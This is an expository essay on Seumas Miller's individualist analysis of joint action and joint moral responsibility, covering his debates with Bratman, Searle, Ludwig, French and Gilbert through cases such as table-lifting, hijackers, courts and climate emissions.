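# Seumas Miller's individualist theory of joint action and collective moral responsibility

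## Who acts when people act together: Miller's analysis of joint action

Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, has developed a theory of what people do when they act together and who is morally responsible for the result. It addresses whether, when several people cause a harm, the group is responsible or only its members are. Miller and Feltes (2021), in *Collective responsibility and counter-terrorism*, raise this question about terrorist attacks, which people seldom carry out alone. They answer that only individual persons can be morally responsible, whether they act jointly or alone.

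That answer makes Miller an individualist. Individualism is the view that only individual people act, form intentions and bear moral responsibility, so that whatever a group does consists in what its members do and how they are related to one another. Collectivism is the view that some groups are themselves agents or bearers of moral responsibility, over and above their members. Miller's individualism is a claim about agents, and in *Joint Action: The Individual Strikes Back* (2007) he accepts that Finland and the European Union are irreducibly collective entities. His view is also compatible with organisations having causal powers, and with courts sometimes doing well to treat them as if they were moral agents, though he denies that they have minds.

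The phrase "collective responsibility" has two uses in this literature. Marion Smiley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), uses it for the responsibility of the group as such, which she contrasts with the personal and shared responsibility of individuals. Miller rejects collective responsibility in that sense. When he calls people collectively responsible for an outcome, he means that they are jointly responsible, so that each is responsible as an individual, on condition that the others are too. Smiley traces the modern individualist position to Max Weber and to H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blames people for what others did. Miller agrees with Lewis about who can be an agent, but Lewis's complaint does not apply to Miller's version, because in it people answer for outcomes that they themselves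 aimed at.

Miller developed the theory over four decades. He used the idea of a collective end to explain conventions in a 1986 paper, then gave a general analysis of joint action in the article "Joint Action" (1992). *Social Action* (2001) presents that analysis at book length and then treats conventions as a kind of joint action. *Collective Moral Responsibility* (2006) and the handbook chapter *Collective Moral Responsibility as Joint Moral Responsibility* (2020) extend the analysis to ethics.

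### The conditions for a joint action

A joint action consists of several people's individual actions, each of which the person performs for the sake of the same collective end. A collective end is an end that each participant has individually and interdependently with the others, and that one and the same outcome realises for all of them. Miller's examples are mostly homely: two people dancing, tradesmen building a house, robbers burgling one. Miller (2018), in *Joint Epistemic Action*, uses two people lifting a table. Call them Ann and Ben, and suppose that they want the table on the terrace. Putting the formal statement of 2007 together with the plainer one of 2018, they move it jointly if:

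1. Ann intentionally lifts her side, and Ben intentionally lifts his.
2. Each has as an end that the table be on the terrace, and lifts in order to get it there.
3. One state of affairs, this table's being on the terrace, would realise Ann's end and Ben's end at once.
4. Each lifts in the belief, or at least the hope, that the other is lifting or will lift.
5. Each has the end only if the other has it.
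6. They mutually and truly believe all this: it is true, Ann believes it, Ben believes it, Ann believes that Ben believes it, and so on.

In the formal version of Miller's analysis, Ann does her part if and only if she believes that Ben has done, is doing or will do his. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Ann might also want the exercise and try to lift the table whether or not Ben turned up. Miller therefore makes the dependence relative to the end. Ann would not lift *in order to get the table to the terrace* unless she thought Ben might lift too, and if she stopped wanting it there, Ben's lifting would give her no reason to join in. The belief can also be weak. Thinking it quite possible that the other will act is probably enough, and the 2018 paper allows for joint actions that succeed even though one participant expected the other to let him down. But some degree of belief is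 necessary, because nobody can aim at an outcome that she thinks has no chance.

The end on this list exists in Ann's head and in Ben's, and the rest consists of their beliefs, their movements and the way these depend on one another, so nothing on the list is a mental state of the pair. Miller calls this position relational individualism and contrasts it with atomistic individualism, which appeals only to separate people and their separate acts. (In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Social Institutions*, he describes atomistic theories as treating a society as an aggregate of individual persons.) He thinks that several well-known arguments against individualism work only against the atomistic kind. Margaret Gilbert, a leading collectivist, describes people picking mushrooms in the same wood who know about one another and sometimes stop to chat, yet are not picking mushrooms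 together. Miller agrees, and his analysis gives the same result, because the pickers have no collective end. Gilbert also points out that two people can dance together although neither, making the same movements alone, would be dancing. Miller replies that a shared end can make a description true of the whole that is true of neither part. If Fred dials a number and Bill picks up a receiver, together they have a telephone conversation, provided that each had communication as his end.

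Joint action in this sense needs no rules or institutions. For example, two strangers from different cultures, travelling in opposite directions, might find a fallen tree across their path and clear it away together. They follow no convention in doing so, and they may never meet again. Miller needs this to be possible because he later explains conventions and institutions through joint action, and that explanation would be circular if every joint action presupposed an institution.

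Miller extends the two-person formula to larger undertakings, in which no one's contribution need depend on everybody else's. The contributions can differ in kind, and they can be thousands of miles or hundreds of years apart, as with the building of the Great Wall of China. He even allows collective ends of which the participants are not conscious, such as a social class's end of exploiting workers, and keeps the condition of mutual belief by adding that beliefs can be unconscious too. This last extension seems problematic, because if people can be unaware of both the end and their beliefs about it, it is hard to see what evidence would distinguish a class with a collective end from many people each looking after themselves.

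### Taking the conditions away

If Ben merely trips and his shoulder catches under the edge, the table rises, but only Ann has lifted anything. Joint action can also fail because a helper does not share the end. Suppose Ben lifts the table because Ann asked him to, without knowing or caring where it is going. Miller counts this as a form of cooperation but not, strictly, as joint action, because one person has an end and the other assists without sharing it, perhaps without knowing of it. Presumably Ann and Ben still jointly get the table off the floor, if each has that as an end, but they do not jointly furnish the terrace. The same pair can be parties to a joint action relative to one end but not another, which matters a great deal if they are lifting a crate of explosives that one of them takes for furniture.

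A case that Frederick Schmitt offered as a counterexample to Miller's theory illustrates the need for a single outcome. Gus and Heather are strangers, both rather deaf and blind, and a third person gives each of them one side of a board to hold. At first neither knows that the other is there. After they find out, each adopts the end of holding up his or her own side. Schmitt says that they are still not acting jointly, but that Miller's theory implies they are. Miller agrees that there is no joint action but denies that his theory implies one. Gus's end is that his side stay up and Heather's is that hers stay up, so no single state of affairs is the end of both.

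Suppose two soldiers under fire from a sniper spot him at the same moment, and both shoot to kill. His death would realise both soldiers' ends, but each would have had that end whatever the other was aiming at, so they share it only by coincidence. An end is collective only if each participant has it because the others do. In a footnote, Miller considers the reply that each soldier really aims at killing the sniper *himself*. If that is right, he says, he would have to revise his account so that each participant's end includes making his own contribution. He does not regard the change as fatal, though the common outcome would then be only part of what each person aims at.

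Openness can fail even when the other conditions are more or less met. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, whose theory differs from Miller's, imagines two house painters who both want to use the same brand of paint, but each wrongly thinks the other insists on a rival brand. Each secretly swaps the contents of the other's can. Ludwig observes that they intentionally paint the house together but do not intentionally use the brand they both want together. On Miller's conditions, the reason would be that neither has a true belief about the other's end.

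In Schmitt's hardest case, two people depend on each other but do not seem to act jointly. Two hermits, Sim and Tim, each leave food in the forest as tribute to a god called Chocolate. Neither has enough for an adequate offering, so each relies on the other's food. Miller answers that whether they act jointly depends on exactly what each wants. If Tim's end is that Tim offer tribute, and Sim's is that Sim offer tribute, they have different ends and are not acting jointly. If each wants there to be enough food to assuage Chocolate, whoever brings it, they have a collective end, and Miller thinks most people would then call it a joint action. This is a fair answer, but it shows how much the theory depends on fine differences between ends. Someone watching the two hermits could not see these differences and would have to ask Tim whether he would be content if Sim brought nearly all the food.

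Schmitt challenges the requirement of interdependence with the example of Alan and Betty, who lift a sofa from either side. Each promised to do so, and each would lift even if the other did not. Miller replies that if each is sure the other will not lift, they are not acting jointly, and if each lifts because the other might, their actions are interdependent. This reply does not cover the case in which Betty fully expects Alan to lift but would have kept her promise regardless. Miller's best answer is probably his point that interdependence is relative to an end. Betty has two ends, keeping her word and raising the sofa, and only her pursuit of the second depends on Alan. Ludwig uses a similar case against theories that require mutual belief. Two partners in crime agree on a cover story, and each sticks to it under questioning although he thinks the other has most likely confessed. Since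 each still hopes the other will hold out, they count as acting jointly under the weakened belief condition. A prisoner who had lost that hope and kept silent purely out of honour would not meet the condition.

### Ends, intentions and Bratman's account

Miller's theory of joint action starts from ends, whereas most others start from intentions. He argues that either can occur without the other. A person who raises an arm for no reason does so intentionally, but has no further purpose and uses no means. Miller's poor marksman fires at a distant clay pigeon in order to hit it, but fully expects to miss. Hitting it is his end, but he does not intend to hit it, because on Miller's view a person who intends something in the proper sense believes he can achieve it. Lloyd Reinhardt gives another example in *The Big Stick*, his 2002 review of *Social Action*. A farmer keeps up his land in the hope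 that his son will go on farming it, though he is almost certain that the son will sell to a developer. The farmer works for the sake of a future he does not intend. Ends also differ from desires, because to have an end is to be set on something, and a person can want many things without being set on any of them.

The distinction matters in joint action because no one participant usually controls the outcome. Ann cannot get the table to the terrace alone, and a soldier can fight in order to win a battle that he expects to lose. The distinction also lets Miller limit each person's intentions to their own actions. Ann intends to lift her side and has beliefs or hopes about Ben lifting his, but she need not intend anything about what Ben does. Some participants do have such intentions, as when a superior orders a subordinate to do his part and intends him to do it, but Miller takes these to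 come from the superior's authority and not to be required for joint action.

Here he disagrees with Michael Bratman, whose account is the best-known attempt to explain shared intention in terms of individual minds. For Bratman, two people share an intention to do J when each intends *that we J*. Each must also intend that they do J because of both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together, and all this must be common knowledge between them. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), Bratman restricts his account to small groups without a chain of command, so it covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor.

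Bratman's intention that we J is partly about what the other person will do. Such intentions are possible, although some philosophers have doubted that anyone can intend what another person will do. In Ludwig's example, a host can intend that Sue not drink too much at the party, and carry out that intention by hiding the bottles, without supposing that he controls Sue. But Miller has a good case that joint action does not require intentions of this kind. Hunters who throw spears at a tiger want the tiger dead. They do not also need to have hunting together as an end, although dancers do need to aim at dancing together, since that is what a dance for two consists in. Miller's conditions cover both cases.

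Miller drops Bratman's requirement that the participants' plans fit together. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the table on the terrace, but each openly intends to carry it through the door the other has ruled out. Bratman would say they do not yet share an intention. The conditions Miller lists do not clearly exclude them, as long as both keep lifting.

### Searle's objection

John Searle, an American philosopher of mind and language, argued in 1990 that no combination of individual attitudes is enough for joint action. In his view, when people act together, each of them has a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this", from which the person's own part derives. Like Miller, Searle rejected group minds, since he thought these intentions exist only in individual heads. But he held that they are a basic kind of mental state that can't be reduced to "I intend" plus beliefs about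 others. Ludwig's *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* begins with one of Searle's examples, in which people sitting in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers in an outdoor ballet could make the same movements, but only the dancers would be doing something together.

Miller can easily explain the park case, since the dancers have a collective end and the people escaping the rain do not. The business-school case is harder. (Searle aimed it at a 1988 analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, a different Miller.) The graduates of a business school have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people benefit society by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to help humanity by getting rich, knows that the others intend the same, and acts independently of them. Searle says that these graduates have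 no we-intention, but that they do have one in a second version of the case, where they make a pact to help humanity in this way. If the individual attitudes are the same in both versions, something other than individual attitudes must make the difference.

Miller grants that the intention to benefit everyone does not reduce to individual *intentions*. He calls it a collective end, which is individual in another way. He then distinguishes two ways of understanding the graduates. If they want both wealth for its own sake and the common good, the same actions are individual relative to the first end and parts of a joint action relative to the second. If they want only the common good and pursue wealth as a means to it, they are simply acting jointly.

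This shows that the theory can describe graduates who have joined forces. It does less to show why the theory excludes graduates who have not, and Miller's reply does not separate the two versions. His conditions can, however. A graduate who acts without reference to anyone else would pursue the common good whatever the others were aiming at, just as each soldier would have shot at the sniper whatever the others did. These graduates share an end, but their ends are not interdependent, so they do not act jointly. After the pact, each may keep pursuing the end because the others do. The individual attitudes therefore differ between the two versions, and Searle's argument fails against any analysis that includes interdependence. This answer is weak when the pact is between people so devoted to humanity that each would have carried on without it. Searle would say that they act together, and Miller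 would have to find some narrower end, such as keeping up a common effort, that each of them has only because the others have it.

Searle also argued that individualists cannot explain what it is to do something only as part of *our* doing it, or to act as a member of a group. Miller takes the group to be the people who share a given collective end. Suppose A, B and C are building a house and, in their holidays, a sailing boat. When A puts up a wall, he acts as a member of the house-building group, because the wall serves the end of a finished house. When he makes a mast, he acts as a member of the boat-building group. If the three spend $50,000 on bricks, they do so as house-builders, although the two groups have the same members. Miller extends the same basic idea to organisations with many roles by adding further concepts, including what he calls layered structures of joint actions.

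Miller's last objection is that Searle never explains in detail what a collective intention is. Leo Zaibert makes much the same criticism in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, calling Searle's remarks scanty and general. The lack of detail in Searle's account does not prove Miller right, and Searle could answer that a basic notion has no parts to spell out. But Ludwig offers a different individualist analysis, which makes that answer harder to accept. On his analysis, "we sang the national anthem" means that there was one singing of which each of us was an agent, and people who intend to sing it together each intend that they all do so by way of a plan they share. The business-school graduates have no such intention, so his analysis excludes them too, and it uses only the concepts we already need to describe one person's intentions.

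## From joint action to moral responsibility, in small groups and large organisations

Once Ann and Ben have put the table on the terrace, both are responsible for its being there, although nobody would praise or blame them for it. Miller and Feltes call this natural responsibility. A person is naturally responsible for whatever she does intentionally, provided that her intention is under her control and causes the action in the right way. When several people perform a joint action, they are collectively responsible for it in this sense, which means only that they performed it.

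Institutional responsibility comes from a role. A police officer may have a duty to make an arrest, and a team of officers may have a joint duty to find a bomber. Each officer then has a duty to do his part because the team will probably succeed if they all do theirs. Moral responsibility is responsibility for things that matter morally. Miller and Feltes mention "at least four senses" of responsibility but explain only these three. The fourth is probably the responsibility of people in authority for what their subordinates do on orders, which Miller lists separately in his 2006 paper.

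### The inference to joint moral responsibility

Miller argues that if several people are jointly responsible, naturally or institutionally, for a morally significant outcome, then, other things being equal, they are jointly morally responsible for it. It can then be reasonable to praise or blame them, and possibly to reward or punish them. We already reason this way about individuals, holding a person morally responsible for a morally significant action if she performs it intentionally.

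The principle makes sense only for outcomes that people have brought about. Miller and Feltes point out that the law in apartheid South Africa required the police to forcibly move black people to desolate "homelands". This institutional duty did not become a moral duty just because the removals mattered morally. But the officers who carried out the removals were jointly morally responsible for them and deserved blame.

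On Miller's account, each participant in a joint action is individually responsible for his own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the outcome. When terrorists flew American Airlines Flight 11 into the World Trade Center in 2001, at least one operated the controls, another navigated, and the rest used violence and threats to keep the crew and passengers from intervening. In Miller's view, the navigator was individually responsible for navigating but not for the others' violence in the cabin. All of them were jointly responsible for murdering the passengers and the people in the tower, because each acted for the sake of that collective end.

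It may seem too lenient to say that the hijacker flying the plane was not responsible for violence he was counting on. Miller can probably reply that all the hijackers shared the end of keeping the crew out of the cockpit. If so, they were jointly responsible for that too, and each man was individually responsible only for the particular blow he struck or threat he made.

Taken literally, Miller's condition that each participant is responsible only if the others are too would excuse too many people. Suppose Ann and Ben carry a crate of explosives into a crowded station, and Ben believes it contains furniture. Ben is not morally responsible for the explosion, but his ignorance can't excuse Ann. The condition makes more sense as an account of when responsibility is *joint*. If Ben has an excuse, Ann is responsible on her own, having used him merely as a means of moving the crate.

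### Armies and courts

A battle involves thousands of people, most of whom never meet. Miller analyses it as a layered structure of joint actions, a large joint action whose parts are also joint actions. In Miller and Feltes's version, an infantry platoon takes and holds enemy ground (j1), tank crews destroy the enemy's guns (j2), and pilots provide air cover for both (j3). Together these make up J, winning the battle, and the collective end of each unit serves the collective end of J. An infantryman is therefore jointly responsible with his platoon for taking the ground, and with the members of all the units for the victory.

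In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Miller supposes that the units' actions are each necessary for victory and together sufficient. This is rarely true of individual soldiers' actions. Miller has conceded elsewhere that in organisations a threshold number of contributions is usually enough, and that the threshold is vague.

Large joint actions can also take a long time. In his 2021 review of Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Miller imagines a years-long relay around the world in which thousands of people each walk a kilometre and hand on a baton. Many of the walkers have not heard of the relay when its early stages take place, so Miller argues that they had no intentions about what the early walkers did. This conflicts with accounts like Ludwig's, on which participants intend one another's contributions. But the walkers can believe that the others have walked or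 will walk their stages, and can aim for the whole relay to be completed. The case also suggests a limit on responsibility. Someone who joins a murderous campaign in its third year helps to bring about its final outcome, but it is hard to see how he could be responsible for the first year's killings.

A criminal trial has a different structure, because the people involved must not do one another's jobs. Miller calls it a chain of institutional responsibility, in which people in separate roles pass their results along in sequence and share one further collective end. Detectives investigating a terrorist bombing gather evidence and interview suspects to find out who did it. They give a brief of evidence to the prosecutors, and later a jury deliberates and reaches a verdict. The detectives aim to establish factual guilt and the jurors to decide legal guilt, but both have the further end that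 the court convict the guilty and not the innocent. This common end requires a strict separation of roles, because a detective who pressured a juror to reach the right verdict would compromise the process.

When the court convicts the right person, the detectives and jurors are clearly jointly responsible on Miller's theory, because they jointly achieved their aim. A wrongful conviction is a harder case, because it is the opposite of their collective end. If the detectives invented the evidence and the jurors reasonably believed it, only the detectives deserve blame. If the detectives and jurors were all careless, Miller would have to say that they jointly failed in a duty. Miller and Feltes do allow for this kind of backward-looking institutional responsibility.

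### The whole outcome or a share of it

Miller and Feltes hold each participant responsible for realising the collective end, and don't divide that responsibility by the number of participants. A person's causal contribution can be minor and indirect, as long as she intends to make it and has the outcome as her ultimate end. They allow differences of degree. Among the Islamic State members who attacked the Iraqi city of Mosul, for example, leaders would bear more responsibility than others, and people the group forced to take part would bear less. Someone who only gives terrorists money may fall outside the layered structure, but is still likely to be culpable as an individual.

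Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, gives a fuller argument against dividing responsibility. Ten men beat another man to death, and each lands an equal share of the blows. If responsibility were proportional to causal contribution, each would be responsible for a tenth of the death, and a gang could make its members almost blameless by recruiting a million more. Ludwig thinks each man is as much to blame as if he had killed the victim alone, because each intends to bring about the death, as a lone killer does. Each man's plan relies on the others' blows just as a lone killer's plan relies on things he does not control, such as his gun working or his victim keeping to a routine.

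Ludwig reaches the same verdict if some men hit harder than others, or if any nine of the ten would have been enough. He compares the second case to Two-Gun Pete, who always shoots his victims with two guns at once. Nobody would excuse Pete just because one bullet would have been enough.

Ludwig says this argument works on Miller's theory too. Miller requires participants to have the outcome as an end, which is weaker than intending it but seems to be enough for blame. Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, discuss a clumsy marksman who kills an innocent person and protests that he didn't think he would succeed. They argue that this is no excuse unless he means he didn't really want to kill. They also cite experiments suggesting that ordinary people's judgments of blame don't depend on how skilled the shooter was.

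Ludwig's view that blame is equal and Miller's view that it varies by degree are easier to reconcile than they look. Coercion would reduce a lone killer's blame, so it can also reduce one gang member's. Ludwig leaves out hierarchies for lack of space. He could say that a leader is no more responsible for the death than the others, but is also responsible for recruiting them and giving the orders.

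Blomberg and Hindriks add that people who do wrong together are normally more blameworthy than people who do the same wrong side by side. They concede that not everyone they have asked shares this intuition. They argue that each partner in a robbery intends both the robbery and the success of the other's intention to commit it, which normally shows a worse will. They take this view of the partners' intentions from Bratman's account of shared intention. Miller does not require such intentions for joint action, so on his theory the extra blame would apply only to those who happen to have them.

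### People who work only for pay

Some soldiers fight only because their own side would shoot them for deserting. Miller and Feltes accept that such soldiers may not share responsibility for winning the battle, since winning was not among their ends. Employees seldom face such threats, but many may care just as little about what their employer is trying to achieve. If so, much of what organisations do is not joint action by Miller's definition, and his argument does not show that all their members are jointly responsible for it.

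Miller answered this objection in one sentence in an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, saying that people can perform joint actions for individual ends and that there can be "quasi-joint actions". In the October 2025 revision, he states the objection but leaves out the reply. It was not a strong reply, because the argument for joint moral responsibility depends on the collective end and so does not cover actions whose participants have no such end.

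Miller also says that a collective end can be implicit in how people behave, or latent, meaning that it remains an end of the institution's members even when nobody is pursuing it. This seems right for a nurse who spends an afternoon filling in forms without thinking about anyone's health, but it does not fit a clerk who has never cared what his company makes. If he would not mind the company giving up its purpose while continuing to pay him, then calling that purpose his latent end credits him with an end that only other people have, which an individualist should be especially reluctant to do.

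A better reply is that pay can be a person's reason for adopting an end. If a removal firm pays Ann and Ben only for tables that arrive, each of them aims at getting the table to the terrace because that is how they earn their money. Much ordinary work is similar, and workers on a car production line usually do aim at finished cars. But the reply does not extend to an organisation's highest purposes. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2010 book, *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions*, Miller regards profit as only a proximate end of business corporations, which ought ultimately to serve collective goods. An employee can be quite indifferent to what the corporation is ultimately for.

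Bratman's recent theory of institutions, which Miller summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for indifferent members. A "kernel" of people intend that everyone follow the institution's rules, and a "penumbra" of others comply because the kernel induces them to, for instance through sanctions. Miller could similarly hold committed members jointly responsible for what the organisation ultimately brings about, and indifferent ones only for their own work and the smaller outcomes they aim at. But then a typist who knowingly prepares the orders for a massacre, purely for the salary, would not be jointly responsible for the massacre. Like Ben when he lifts the table only because Ann asks him to, she helps without sharing the end. Miller would have to blame her for knowingly helping, which might be blame enough but would not come from his account of joint responsibility.

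### Failures to act

If two lifeguards have a joint duty to rescue swimmers and both stay in their chairs, they have jointly failed to do what their roles require. The bystanders in a case Virginia Held made famous in 1970 have no such roles. They are subway passengers, strangers to one another, who watch one person beat another and do nothing. In one later variant, the attacker is clearly too strong for any single passenger but not for several together. The passengers have performed no joint action and have no collective end, so the principle that makes the hijackers jointly responsible does not apply to them. In the abstract of his 2020 handbook chapter, Miller says that his theory extends to "some central categories" of failures to perform joint actions.

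In *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, Petersson agrees with Held that it can be plausible to hold a loose collection of people responsible for failing to act together. He argues that such a group sometimes counts as an agent, in a weak sense that does not reduce to the agency of individuals. Miller does not need a group agent here if each passenger had a duty of her own. That duty would have to be to try to start a joint action, by shouting for help or stepping forward. If it were only a duty to join in if the others do, each passenger could excuse herself by truthfully saying that nobody else moved. Miller's weak condition on belief allows for a duty to try, since a passenger can make restraining the attacker her end as long as she thinks it quite possible that others will follow.

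Even so, a crowd that stands by has not always failed in a duty of this kind. In *The limits of joint duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2014) thinks that joint duties explain such cases better than individual duties to cooperate do, but that people in random collections rarely acquire them. This seems plausible, because strangers often can't tell what is needed or whether others would help.

### Outcomes that nobody aimed at

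Miller's theory can account for some results that participants did not want. He describes voting as a joint institutional mechanism, a procedure that turns many people's actions into a result that not all of them aimed at. Miller explains in *Joint Epistemic Action* that when Smith beats Jones in an election, Jones's supporters did not aim at Smith's victory, but everyone who voted in good faith had the collective end that whoever got the most votes should win. It seems to follow that Jones's supporters are jointly responsible for the election producing a winner, but not for that winner being Smith.

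The theory has more difficulty with cases where people share no procedure and no end. In 2001 Miller wrote that collective responsibility "presupposes, and is heavily reliant on, the notion of joint action". Blomberg and Hindriks disagree. They imagine two robbers who have separately staked out the same bank. One wants the money behind the counter and the other the customers' jewellery and phones. Neither dares to act alone, because the customers might overpower the first and the bank's staff might call the police on the second. Each works out the other's plan, expects the other to act, and goes ahead. Blomberg and Hindriks hold that each is responsible for both robberies, even though the two have no common end.

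Miller could reply that the robbers do have a collective end. Each needs staff and customers to be at gunpoint at the same time, and each has that end only because the other does. If they are also open enough with each other to meet the mutual belief condition, they are acting jointly relative to this narrower end. But this reply fails for a case Ludwig describes, in which nobody needs anybody else. An aquarium pays a dollar for every bucket of water that anyone pours into a tank. Ten men are filling it independently when a toddler falls in. Each man sees this and realises that the child will drown when the tank is full, but they all keep pouring. They have no collective end, yet Ludwig is surely right that they are responsible for the death. Miller's best option is probably to call it a joint omission, since the men could easily have stopped and pulled the child out. The theory would then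 rightly hold them responsible, but for failing to rescue the child rather than for pouring the water.

Ludwig contrasts the tank case with one in which twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car. Each bystander is responsible only for her own theft, because the total loss is the sum of twenty separate losses. The child's death is not a sum of smaller harms, so Ludwig holds each of the ten men fully responsible for it.

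Climate change seems to be more like the tank. Emissions add up, but we cannot divide a flood into millions of tiny floods and assign one to each driver. Ludwig admits that it may seem incredible to hold each person in an affluent society fully to blame. He notes that people must balance this obligation against many others, and he thinks their minimal duty is to support effective government policy, for example by voting for it. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, a paper accepted for publication in 2024, defends a more demanding duty. It argues that emitters who could do otherwise belong to a group that collectively does harm, and should try to leave it by taking steps such as cutting their emissions.

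Miller's theory does not treat emitters as a group in that way. In *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, Kopec and Miller (2018) contrast two people walking together with Americans' yearly output of 4.8 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide, which they call "a mere collective action". They say nobody thinks that it involves a shared intention. So the people who produced the emissions are not jointly responsible for the resulting harm in the way that the hijackers were for the murders.

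In 2011 Miller applied his theory to climate change, considering responsibility both for causing the problem and for dealing with it. The theory is much better suited to responsibility for dealing with it. People who know about the danger can adopt the collective end of reducing emissions, and Miller describes designing a climate policy as a joint search for the means to that end. Governments can then carry out the policy through a layered structure of joint actions. People who ought to take part but do not are in much the same position as Held's passengers, although they have had decades to organise.

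## The dispute with French, Gilbert and Pettit over group agents

Peter French, Margaret Gilbert and Philip Pettit all think that Miller's kind of theory leaves out an agent, the group itself, but for different reasons. French appeals to how organisations make decisions, Gilbert to the commitments people make to one another, and Pettit to cases in which a group reaches a judgement that none of its members shares. Miller and the Finnish philosopher Pekka Mäkelä replied to Gilbert, Pettit and Russell Hardin in a joint paper of 2005. Mäkelä (2013), in *Collective Responsibility: Against Collectivism*, summarises that paper as an attack on the idea of assigning moral responsibility "to a collective as a single entity". French was not among the 2005 paper's main targets, so Miller's answer to him has to be found in other work.

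### French on organisations

French argues from the way we talk about groups. A committee can disband, a team can lose a football game and a legislature can pass an amendment, but no individual can do these things. According to Smiley's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French thinks that individualists cannot explain such statements. This argument is weak on its own. Stones can lie scattered across a field although no single stone can, and nobody infers that the stones form a further object. When a committee disbands, its members stop meeting as a committee, much as Fred and Bill have a telephone conversation that neither could have alone.

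French's argument from organisation is stronger. He distinguishes an aggregate, a mere collection of people, from a conglomerate, whose identity is more than the sum of its members' identities. A conglomerate has procedures for choosing what to do, roles with defined powers, and stricter standards of conduct than society's. When the board of a chemical company votes to fit cheaper valves, after engineers and accountants have sent reports up the hierarchy, the company's rules turn the directors' votes into a company decision. The reason for that decision may be a cost-cutting policy that no current director wrote or likes. If the public protests, the company can reverse the policy. French requires a moral agent to be able to act intentionally, weigh reasons and change harmful behaviour in response to criticism, and the company seems to do all three. It also remains the same company after every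 director has retired.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Miller lists French among those who believe that institutions are agents, and he answers arguments of this type with a point of Ludwig's. The Supreme Court of the United States could have had different justices when it ruled that segregation was unconstitutional, which may suggest that the Court is something other than its justices. But "the Supreme Court" works like "the President", a description that picks out whoever holds the office at the time. Someone else could have been President, and we do not conclude that the presidency is an agent distinct from the person who holds it. On this reading, what the Court does at any time is what its justices do then. The philosopher Brian Epstein points out that a ruling also depends on facts outside the justices, such as the constitutional provisions that give their votes legal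 force. Miller agrees, but takes this to show only that what the justices do depends on what other people did, including those who wrote the Constitution.

Ludwig's point works well for rulings but less well for old wrongs. If the chemical company poisoned a river sixty years ago, everyone who took part may be dead, but people may still blame the company. Miller would have to say that the present managers inherit a duty to clean the river, which comes with their positions and the company's assets, but that nobody alive is to blame. French could reply that this supports his view, since the company is guilty and its present managers are not. But it is hard to see what the company's guilt would add once the managers have accepted the duty and admitted what their predecessors did.

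French also holds that a company's blame does not automatically pass to the people in it. He and Patricia Werhane independently defended a strong version of this claim, which Garrett (1989) discusses. On this version, sometimes nobody can redistribute a corporation's moral responsibility to individuals, even in principle. Garrett notes that the view is politically attractive because it gives people outraged by a company a legitimate target, while people who sympathise with its managers can go on insisting that the managers are innocent. To show that such blame exists, defenders of the view need a case where the group is at fault and its members are not, and the best candidates come from Pettit and David Copp.

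### Gilbert on joint commitment

Gilbert's argument applies to groups as small as two. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) considers Ben, who says of himself and Celia, "We're going shopping", and would be annoyed if someone took him to mean two separate intentions. She argues that Ben and Celia have a joint commitment, which they make together and which obligates each to the other. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the other, and once both know this, they are committed to intending "as a body" to go shopping. Gilbert calls people committed in this way a plural subject. They do not need an explicit agreement. If Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and the two exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, they already share an intention.

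The best evidence for Gilbert's view is how people react when someone backs out. Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop when Queenie announces that she is going no further. Rom is likely to think she can't just decide that, whereas he would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. Gilbert concludes that one party cannot cancel a shared intention without the other's agreement, and that each owes it to the other to do her part. She does not think this obligation has to be moral. Personal intentions do not seem to explain it, because a person can normally drop her own intention whenever she likes.

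Gilbert then argues that people can share an intention that none of them has. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned realises that the whole climb will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive. Olive has also secretly given up on reaching the top. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks that this is true. If she is right, shared intentions cannot be built out of individual intentions, and Miller's theory faces the same difficulty because neither hiker has reaching the top as an end. Bratman responds that they stopped sharing the intention once Ned changed his mind. Miller's theory implies the same, although Ned and Olive may still be jointly walking up the lower half.

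Kopec and Miller argue that joint commitment and shared intention can each exist without the other. In their Saboteurs case, a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a strategically important bridge. Every volunteer happens to be a conscientious objector who secretly wants to obstruct the war, and none of them knows this about the others. They publicly agree to build the bridge as a team, with each doing his part. One loses a crucial piece of equipment, another mixes the concrete wrongly, and the bridge is never finished. The official in charge tells her superior that the team does not really share any intention to build it. Kopec and Miller think she is obviously right, but on Gilbert's account the volunteers' open agreement is enough for a joint commitment.

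Gilbert could say that nobody can join a commitment without some intention of carrying it out. Given what she says about Ned and Olive, she cannot require the intention to last, but those two did start out meaning to reach the top, so perhaps it is needed only at the beginning. Kopec and Miller answer that it would be odd for personal intentions to matter so much in setting up a shared intention and not at all in keeping it going. They also change the case so that the volunteers are sincere at first and turn to sabotage after learning that the war is unjust. This does not help them much, because the volunteers are now in the same position as Ned and Olive, and anyone who accepts Gilbert's verdict about the hill can accept it about the bridge. The original case is more damaging to Gilbert. We do hold people to agreements they never meant to keep, so it is plausible that the saboteurs are committed,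 but it is very hard to believe that they intend to build a bridge.

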